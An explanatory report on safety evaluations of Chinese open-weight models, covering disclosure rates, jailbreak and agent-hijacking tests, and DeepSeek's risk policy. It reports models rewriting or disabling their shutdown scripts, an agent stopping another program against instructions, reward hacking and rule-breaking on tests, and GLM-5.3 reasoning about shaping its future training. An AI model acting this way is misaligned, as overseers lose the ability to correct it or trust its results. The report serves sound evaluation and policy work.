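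Other findings would be more directly useful to a company training a model. When as little as 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. A developer that buys data from many suppliers could easily miss that many flawed examples. Agents that stored memories of earlier tasks or built their own tools sometimes developed unsafe behavior, and written safety reminders protected against it only superficially. A training method from Liu and colleagues was more successful against manipulation, reducing the effect of persuasive arguments on a model's opinions by up to 62%.

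Developers in China and elsewhere can use all of this because the report is public. But the laboratory studied models that were already available, so its results came too late to change those releases.

### What the companies disclose

Chinese companies publish far less about their own testing. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. For nine models, the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

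The nine companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. They released an average of about 95 models each in under six years, so the total must include many small or slightly changed versions that nobody would expect to have their own safety report. Counting only each company's main models might give a higher percentage. China Economic Review also gives no figure for American companies, whose minor releases may be poorly documented too. Still, nine results by launch day for 857 models is very few, and a customer choosing a Chinese model would usually have had no safety results from its developer to read.

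The companies had promised more. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments to look for severe threats by attacking their own models and to be open about what the models can and can't do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments closely followed those of Western companies. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

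Some Chinese model developers publish safety research. Tencent and Alibaba are among the ten most productive companies in ETO's count. Researchers at Tencent's WeChat division worked with Peking University to study hidden triggers that make an AI agent misbehave, and ByteDance's team has published on making models forget harmful material. Such papers show that a company employs people who understand the subject, but customers can't learn from them whether anyone tested the company's latest model.

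In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, with the same rank as Seed, the division that builds its models. But the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data. The department's head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers security, so a department with "safety" in its name may work mostly on data protection or on content that Chinese rules forbid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed a new ByteDance safety department, possibly the same one, among its October topics.

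The same newsletter noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. In October it covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their training tasks, and Moonshot's limits on its Kimi models' help with cyberattacks. These are signs of practical safety work at three companies that had published little about it.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The summary is the closest thing it has released to a Western company's safety framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed models (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

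DeepSeek rates a new model L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, and can release the weights under its standard procedures. A model is L2 if it matches the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. It then needs extra safeguards, an analysis of how close it comes to certain red lines, and approval from an ethics committee. A model is L3 if it equals the leading closed ones, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if the analysis shows a margin of safety. DeepSeek also promises to test every model without its server-side filters before releasing the weights.

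The first two tiers depend on what competitors have already released. DeepSeek's reasoning is presumably that a weaker model adds little danger when anyone can download a stronger one. That is sensible for a single release, but it means the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous open-weight model. Several developers with the same rule could follow one careless release, each arguing that the harm was already done.

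Outsiders will find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the policy, because it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses for the most capable models. The company does promise that future model descriptions will list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company invites outside experts when it sees a need (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

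### Whether the research reaches the companies

DeepSeek's policy is also the clearest sign that an institute has influenced a developer, because it refers to the red-line categories in the second version of the Shanghai framework. Concordia, which co-wrote the framework, had published test results about a week earlier in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

Other influences could explain much of the policy. Its four risk areas are those singled out in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the phrase "systemic risk" in the policy's title is a term from EU law. Chinese measures of April 2026 require companies and universities to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, and DeepSeek may have formed its committee to comply with them. The policy is only days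 old, so no one can yet say whether it has delayed or changed a model.

The institutes seem to have little influence over developers. Shanghai AI Lab can publish a worrying result, but it has no evident power to delay a release. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a "compliance obligation", and that their shortage of computing power leaves less room for testing. Outside research probably won't determine whether a developer spends more time training a model or testing the finished model against attacks.

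State bodies have more leverage, and some employ or work with the same researchers. In March 2026 the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards set up a dedicated working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting he called for anticipating risks from the most advanced models. If companies mostly do what compliance requires, standards could get the laboratory's work into their products more reliably than its reports have. The committee's attention is divided, however, because its priorities for 2026 include data protection and human-like chatbots as well as agent safety and safeguards for models.

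The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, already tests commercial models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. In early results, AI agents on phones and other devices produced little harmful text but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published such results without naming the products, so customers don't learn how a company's product did, and the company avoids much of the embarrassment that might make it act. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

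Outsiders can easily overestimate the distance between institutes and companies, however, because they miss some of the evidence. In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that its writer, who translates Chinese writing on AI for specialists, had missed them. If he can miss ratings of the country's best-known models, a foreign company choosing between Qwen and Llama is unlikely to find them.

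Some of the work is never published in any language. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for the most severe risks, but the sources were anonymous and gave no scope or dates. Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance non-profit in Singapore, attributed such secrecy to incentives, because American companies publish risk assessments partly to attract investors, while a Chinese company that advertises dangerous abilities may attract the attention of the authorities and damage confidence in its products. If she is right, the SemiAnalysis figures reflect how willing companies are to publish, and the companies could be doing much more testing than the figures show.

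Private testing is probably common, since a company with many business customers has good reason to check for embarrassing failures. But it would be little evidence of the institutes' influence, because a developer can run all of its tests without speaking to anyone in Shanghai or at Tsinghua. Outside researchers would also learn little from it, since they can't tell whether a secret test was demanding or brief. The released models are better evidence, because if a company tests hard in private and fixes what it finds, its models should resist attacks by outsiders, whether or not it publishes anything about its testing.

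## DeepSeek's models from R1 to V4

Testers in the United States and China have attacked successive DeepSeek models since 2025, so their results cover several generations of models from a single Chinese developer. The research community around DeepSeek stayed much the same throughout, so location alone can't explain any improvement in the models' safety over that time.

R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company updated it in May 2025 (R1-0528), then released the general-purpose V3.1 that summer and V4 in April 2026. V4 comes in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. The four digits after some model names are dates.

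### CAISI's evaluation of 2025

The evaluation that produced the 94% figure compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. Most of its 19 benchmarks measured performance, and only a few dealt with security.

NIST reports that in CAISI's hijacking tests, which were run in a simulated environment, agents that obeyed the planted instructions sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

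The twelvefold gap doesn't show the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one of the malicious tasks. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Few businesses could use an agent that gives away login codes in more than a third of such attacks, and even 4% would be worrying for an agent that can reach a bank account.

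CAISI's jailbreak test used requests whose malicious purpose was obvious. R1-0528 answered 94% of them and was still the most secure DeepSeek model in the comparison, though it was neither the newest nor the most capable. NIST rates V3.1 as the most capable, so DeepSeek had made its models more capable over the summer without making them more secure.

### The open-weight American model

GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so they may have been helped by filters that DeepSeek's downloaded weights lacked. But gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published, also has to rely on its training, and it did not do as badly as DeepSeek's models. Openness is therefore not a good explanation for the gap.

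NIST's summary gives a single combined figure of 8% for the American models, but this still limits how high gpt-oss's rate could be. If the figure is a simple average of all four models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, at least 62 points below R1-0528. The limit would be lower if the average covered fewer models, and there would be no limit if CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test. Ticong gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models but doesn't make clear whether it covers different models or different kinds of request.

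This arithmetic doesn't work for hijacking. NIST makes that comparison with American "frontier" models, a term that may exclude gpt-oss.

Openness therefore probably explains only part of the jailbreak gap. American origin doesn't guarantee that a model resists jailbreaks either, since they worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick 92% of the time in XL-SafetyBench. The two benchmarks use different requests and attacks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI and Meta trained their open-weight models to very different standards.

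### FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro

In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested V4 Pro for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They asked it for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4 Pro refused every direct request.

They then tried three attacks that required no machine learning expertise. One worked every time and the other two worked 99.6% of the time. The lowest rate in any subject area was 98%. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. By comparison, the newer of the two systems the British institute described took over seven hours to break.

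V4 Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and programming under these jailbreaks, and its answers to the dangerous requests were detailed. Some other jailbreaks impair a model so much that its answers are useless.

Shallow safety training would plausibly explain why V4 Pro refused every direct request but failed almost completely under attack. A model trained this way learns to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples it saw, but not to recognise the same purpose in an unfamiliar form. It can still help with the harmful task, so an attacker only needs to avoid whatever triggers the refusal. This explanation is inferred from the model's behaviour, since Struppek and colleagues didn't examine its internal workings. A benchmark made up only of direct requests would have given V4 Pro a perfect score.

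The attack that worked every time was also the easiest to anticipate, because someone had already written it for an earlier model, V3.2, and shared it on social media. Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have tried the attack before release without hiring anyone from a leading safety group. Either it didn't, or it found that the attack worked and released the model anyway, or it tried to fix the problem and failed. Only a failed fix could plausibly come from a shortage of local expertise.

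People with relevant expertise near DeepSeek were working on this weakness months before V4 came out. By October 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University, which is in DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou, had produced a modified version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to Ticong, Huawei says the model blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better, though this is the company's description of its own product.

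FAR.AI's success rates against V4 Pro are slightly higher than CAISI's 94% against R1-0528, but they don't show that V4 Pro was less safe, because the two teams used different requests and attacks. Rates this close to 100% also make it hard to tell which model has weaker safeguards. Testers would need to run the same tests on successive versions to find out whether DeepSeek's models have become safer.

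### Chinese tests of later versions

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the April and August 2026 versions of V4 Pro and found that safety had improved substantially. The most likely reason is more work by DeepSeek, since neither location nor openness can explain the improvement. The assessment doesn't identify which changes in training made the difference.

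The August version was still vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks, which testers adjust to suit the model. In Concordia's tests, these lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails, Concordia's term for protection added around the model, improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. If Concordia measured the original losses without guardrails, the guardrails recovered less than half of the loss for at least one type of risk.

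The assessment also found that the August version refused to produce persuasive material on harmful topics much more often than the April version. It still refused clearly less often than the other models in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. When the August version did attempt covert manipulation, its attempts were easier to spot than before.

Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas that Concordia examined. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. That limits the harm jailbreaks can do for now, but DeepSeek's next model will probably be more capable and could be just as vulnerable to them.

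Two Chinese groups, Concordia and Fangcun AI, also tested what DeepSeek's models do when nobody has asked for anything harmful and the model is about to lose the chance to finish its task. Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports the results.

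| Model | Condition | Tests in which the model interfered with its shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro 0813 | Without guardrails | 40% |
| V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | Explicitly told to allow shutdown | 2% |

In Concordia's tests, V4 Pro rewrote the script that would have shut it down, and in Fangcun's tests, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software. The 40% and 39% figures may be close by coincidence, since the models and the tests were different.

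The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that V4.1 Flash wasn't trying to stay running no matter what. Fangcun's researchers attribute the interference to a drive to finish the job, which can override caution when nobody has said whether shutdown is acceptable. An operator can therefore prevent most of the interference with one sentence, but has to know to include it. But in a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

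Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise a test. A model that detects it is being tested might behave unusually well, so interference could be more common in real use. It might also treat an artificial scenario as a puzzle with nothing at stake, in which case the tests would overstate the risk. Fangcun did find V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools.

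### What DeepSeek reports about its own training

DeepSeek's technical report on V4, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does little to explain these results. It has chapters on the model's design, training and performance, with separate headings for Chinese writing, search, office work and programming, but no heading mentions safety.

The report does explain how DeepSeek turned a text predictor into a finished product. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them, a form of distillation. Safety isn't among the areas the report gives as examples. DeepSeek must have trained V4 to refuse somehow, since V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, but outside researchers would learn little about how from the report's outline.

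DeepSeek has been more open about its agents' misbehaviour during training. An agent learns by attempting a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Software scores the attempt, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring. An agent told to repair a program might rewrite the tests so the broken program passes, and training would then reinforce the cheating.

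DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's agents were already learning to exploit loopholes and bypass the intended ways of solving problems. The paper it covers, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about computing infrastructure and describes the company's sandbox system. Some of its authors work at Tsinghua, which gives DeepSeek at least one direct link to the Chinese university with the most safety articles.

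Huang and colleagues treat agents as untrustworthy by default, because an agent may corrupt files, use up shared resources or interfere with other parts of the system. They analyse such misbehaviour and restrict what agents can reach. Each sandbox can have its own network rules, which might allow downloads from one software library and block those from another. An agent that sets up a sub-project can't give it permissions the agent lacks. All traffic between the sandboxes and the servers that train the model goes through a single gateway.

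Automatic restrictions make sense at this scale, since one unit of the system runs about three million sandboxes a day and people could watch only a tiny fraction of them. However, the main results in the paper's summary concern speed and memory, not how often agents cheat. Blocking one shortcut also doesn't train a model to stop looking for others. Concordia saw V4 Pro's August version sometimes search directly for answers or exploit vulnerabilities in the test environment. The V4 report already lists a sandbox system for agents, so DeepSeek's precautions at the time had probably not removed this behavior.

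### Downloaded weights or the hosted service

The most serious technical objection to CAISI's results is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. Ticong says CAISI ran all the models this way, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private. If the American companies' filters were on during the security tests, CAISI was comparing American products that included filters with DeepSeek's models alone.

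In the tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which included DeepSeek V4, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, but reached the American models through cloud services with the same filters the public gets. CAISI acknowledges that tests through DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

FAR.AI's test addresses much of this objection for V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues sent all their requests through DeepSeek's official API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model on DeepSeek's servers. Any filters DeepSeek had there in May 2026 stopped almost none of the attacks. The test doesn't show how the hosted R1 would have behaved for users in 2025, and it didn't cover DeepSeek's consumer app.

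The objection is stronger for the August version. Concordia found that this version broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through an API with guardrails. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Testing only the weights would now make DeepSeek's hosted service look less safe than it is.

It would still be the right test for many customers. A company that downloads V4 gets no filters unless it adds some, and other cloud companies host DeepSeek's models on servers DeepSeek doesn't control. CAISI's comparison is a reasonable guide to the risks of running the weights, but a poor way to judge DeepSeek's safety training against Anthropic's.

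The testing method alone can't explain DeepSeek's poor results, either. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, and it appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

### The evaluators' interests

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its listed tasks go beyond measurement to include representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argues that there is no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft, and that the government is attacking open research to protect corporate power.

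Hartford is right that the security results are not evidence of spyware. The login details that NIST mentions were fictional, and agents gave them away after testers planted malicious instructions. If anyone took the commerce secretary's warning about "foreign AI" to mean that DeepSeek spies on its users, these tests don't support that conclusion. But a model that obeys strangers' instructions is a problem for its users, whatever the testers' motives.

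CAISI has also published some good news about DeepSeek. In 2025 it said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but seven months later it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading models, while DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning ability was three to six months behind. Both had a reason to choose favourable tests, although CAISI says that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. The evaluation covered ability and cost but not jailbreaks or hijacking, so it does not directly update the 94% or the twelvefold gap.

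Concordia had the opposite incentive, because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for its assessment, and an evaluator that embarrasses a client may lose the next contract. Concordia says that the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

An American agency, a safety organisation that looks for weaknesses, and Concordia, a Chinese group working for DeepSeek, all found that jailbreaks greatly weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek's models. The size of the effect varied, but the testers used different attacks on different versions. Because their interests differ so much, their agreement is more convincing than any one group's assurance of independence. Concordia had the strongest commercial reason to be kind to DeepSeek, and it still reported large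 drops in safety under attack and a model that rewrote its own shutdown script.

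## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3

Z.ai and Moonshot AI are based in Beijing and, like DeepSeek, release open-weight models. Since all three companies are Chinese and their models are open, neither country nor openness can explain a large difference in safety among them. Researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, though they may not have been involved in the university's safety research.

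Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and tested it the following month. UK AISI found it about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. GLM-5.2 did very well on some of CAISI's safety tests and badly on others.

### Resistance to hijacking

For the hijacking test, CAISI gave each model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. Testers hid instructions in one of these three places to try to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, they tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios, then used the best one on new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

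That is a strong result for a model with no filter around it. Incompetence probably doesn't explain it, since GLM-5.2 is a capable agent and CAISI also checked for malicious tasks that an agent only partly completed. But Z.ai could have found the same 31 attacks and trained the model against them.

In CAISI's second test, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, trying one candidate at a time, which made the test harder to prepare for. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so a different task might change the ranking.

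Filters may account for part of the American models' lead, but they can't explain why GLM-5.2 did better than Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which also had no filters. The most likely explanation is something in Z.ai's training. Z.ai published no hijacking results of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether it deliberately trained the model to resist hijacking.

The company had a commercial reason to do so. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. A hijacked agent harms the paying customer, while a model that helps a criminal mostly harms other people. A company that thought mainly about its customers would work harder to prevent hijacking than misuse, and GLM-5.2's results fit that pattern.

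### Openly malicious requests and neutral ones

Attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so it is hard to train a model to refuse harmful cyber requests. In one test, CAISI avoided this ambiguity by writing 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software), sabotage, and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

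It also refused most of them when the testers used a jailbreak. They tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. Because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful, they checked how many relevant details each reply contained. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave detailed answers under nearly all of FAR.AI's attacks, but FAR.AI's testers spent up to two and a half hours on an attack, while CAISI used only ready-made jailbreaks.

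CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each task, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they like. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a safeguard stopped it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

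SaferAI, a non-profit, got similar results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

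A model can refuse most of CAISI's 30 requests and still accept all of these tasks if it responds to the user's stated purpose and ignores how the work could be used. CAISI similarly concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the user mentions no malicious purpose.

Suppose one user asks for code to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records, which reveals a criminal purpose. Another supplies a browser component and its patch, and asks for a program that takes control of the unpatched version. This second user may be a security engineer who wants to know how urgent the patch is, or a criminal who hopes that many people haven't installed it yet. Both would type the same words, so a criminal who leaves out the intended target doesn't need a jailbreak.

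The format of the tests may matter as well. Each of the 30 malicious requests was a single message, but an exploit task could run to 300 messages, and many of the steps look like ordinary programming, such as running the software, reading a crash report and changing a line of code. If Z.ai trained the model to refuse mainly on single questions, the refusals might not carry over to long technical work. CAISI changed the wording and the format together, so its results can't separate the two explanations. Testers could separate them by giving the model the same exploit tasks with an openly criminal purpose.

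### Whether a model should refuse neutral requests

A model that refused every request to build an exploit would be over-refusing, because security teams write exploits to test their own systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web. Opus 4.7's refusals hindered SaferAI, which had a legitimate reason to ask.

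A company that runs its own model can reduce this conflict by checking who its customers are and relaxing the rules for people it trusts. Once someone has downloaded GLM-5.2, nobody checks who is using it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous abilities openly at all. He considers the benefits to defenders overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

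The American models' filters were on during the safeguard tests, so it is unclear how much of the models' caution comes from their training. CAISI used versions without filters only when measuring the models' hacking ability, to reduce refusals. Filters also don't stop every attack. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

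GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless to anyone trying to cause harm.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined at least some biology questions, while SaferAI recorded no refusals. The choice of questions probably explains this difference too, since CAISI picked its questions because they were sensitive, while SaferAI's tasks also had peaceful uses.

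All these tests left the model's weights unchanged. Because anyone who downloads the model can also edit the weights to remove its refusals, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks would do little to stop a criminal who can edit the weights, but it could still stop people who can only write prompts.

Z.ai's links with Tsinghua might have helped it do better than DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the evidence for this is weak. Moonshot is based in the same city, and DeepSeek also has a link with Tsinghua. A company's own decisions about what to train for seem a more likely reason for such differences.

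### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published a joint assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with both "without pushback".

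Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so its lack of refusals matters more. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the testers supplied the initial access, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. The best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten, but the testers had disabled their filters, so the assessment compares the models' abilities and can't show whether Kimi K3's safeguards are weaker than the American models'.

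The assessment also doesn't cover hijacking, biology or openly malicious requests. The testers say Kimi K3's hosting limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 might refuse a request that mentions a crime but accept the same work when it is described neutrally. It refused Concordia's requests for harmful persuasive material more often than DeepSeek's V4 Pro did.

The available evidence doesn't show whether Kimi K3 is safer overall than GLM-5.2. Kimi K2.6 did worse than GLM-5.2 on CAISI's biology questions and appeared easier to hijack, but it predates Kimi K3, and Moonshot may have changed its training since. The safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 failed to stop work on neutral exploit tasks.

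The lack of evidence is partly due to testers' priorities. According to an article in Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute, which had published only on American systems until 2026. The writer, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the US State Department, adds that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but the results "languish[ed] internally for months". Governments have published less criticism for Chinese developers to respond to than for American ones, and some weaknesses in Chinese models may have lasted longer as a result.

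### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more careful with its next model. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA reports that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme.

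Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen's report on the launch. The safeguards were meant to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. So Z.ai was trying to solve the problem GLM-5.2 had with neutral requests.

This was a change from June. The Next Web says that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found no results from the company on the model's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its findings, so outside criticism may have contributed to the change. The new model's greater ability would also have given Z.ai a reason to be careful, even without criticism.

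Training is the only layer Z.ai described that is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy lacks the screening and monitoring. Waiting two weeks can give defenders and testers some time, but it doesn't change which requests the downloaded model will refuse.

Later tests suggest that the training did little to prevent cyber misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

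Fasano and colleagues published this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had given its own most capable hacking model only to selected defenders. Evidence that open release is dangerous supports that policy and could also bring the company customers. If the safeguards on Claude included filters, the comparison has the same weakness as CAISI's comparison. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

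Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also found no refusals when it ran the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. It completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

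These findings may differ from GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks because the newer model is easier to misuse or because the attacks were different. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai scaled up the training method it had used for GLM-5.2, with more varied simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks. This training rewards the model for completing tasks, which could weaken its tendency to refuse if few of the tasks are ones it should decline. However, CAISI's jailbreak test used openly malicious requests, so a direct comparison would require giving both models the same requests and attacks.

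TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence after the joint assessment, so other people probably already had copies by October 2026, when Concordia reported Moonshot's limits on help with cyberattacks. Limits on Moonshot's own service can't affect those copies, and criminals can ignore the licence. If Moonshot trains the limits into later models, they will at least apply to people who download the weights and use them unaltered.

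### What GLM-5.3 did without a malicious user

In another of Irregular's tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway, and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, because the model produced the expected answer by breaking a rule central to the test. A customer who checked only the answers would have thought the model was doing well.

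Memorised code also contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed in a separate flaw-finding test, according to Pogorelec. No instruction forbade using it in that test, and the model had sometimes already found the flaw and used its memory only as support. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so the habit isn't unique to Z.ai's model. Deliberately breaking an explicit instruction is more worrying, because people who give an agent access to their systems depend on it to respect the limits they set.

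*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might influence its later training. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model developed this habit during reinforcement learning, as it learned to think about how to earn rewards.

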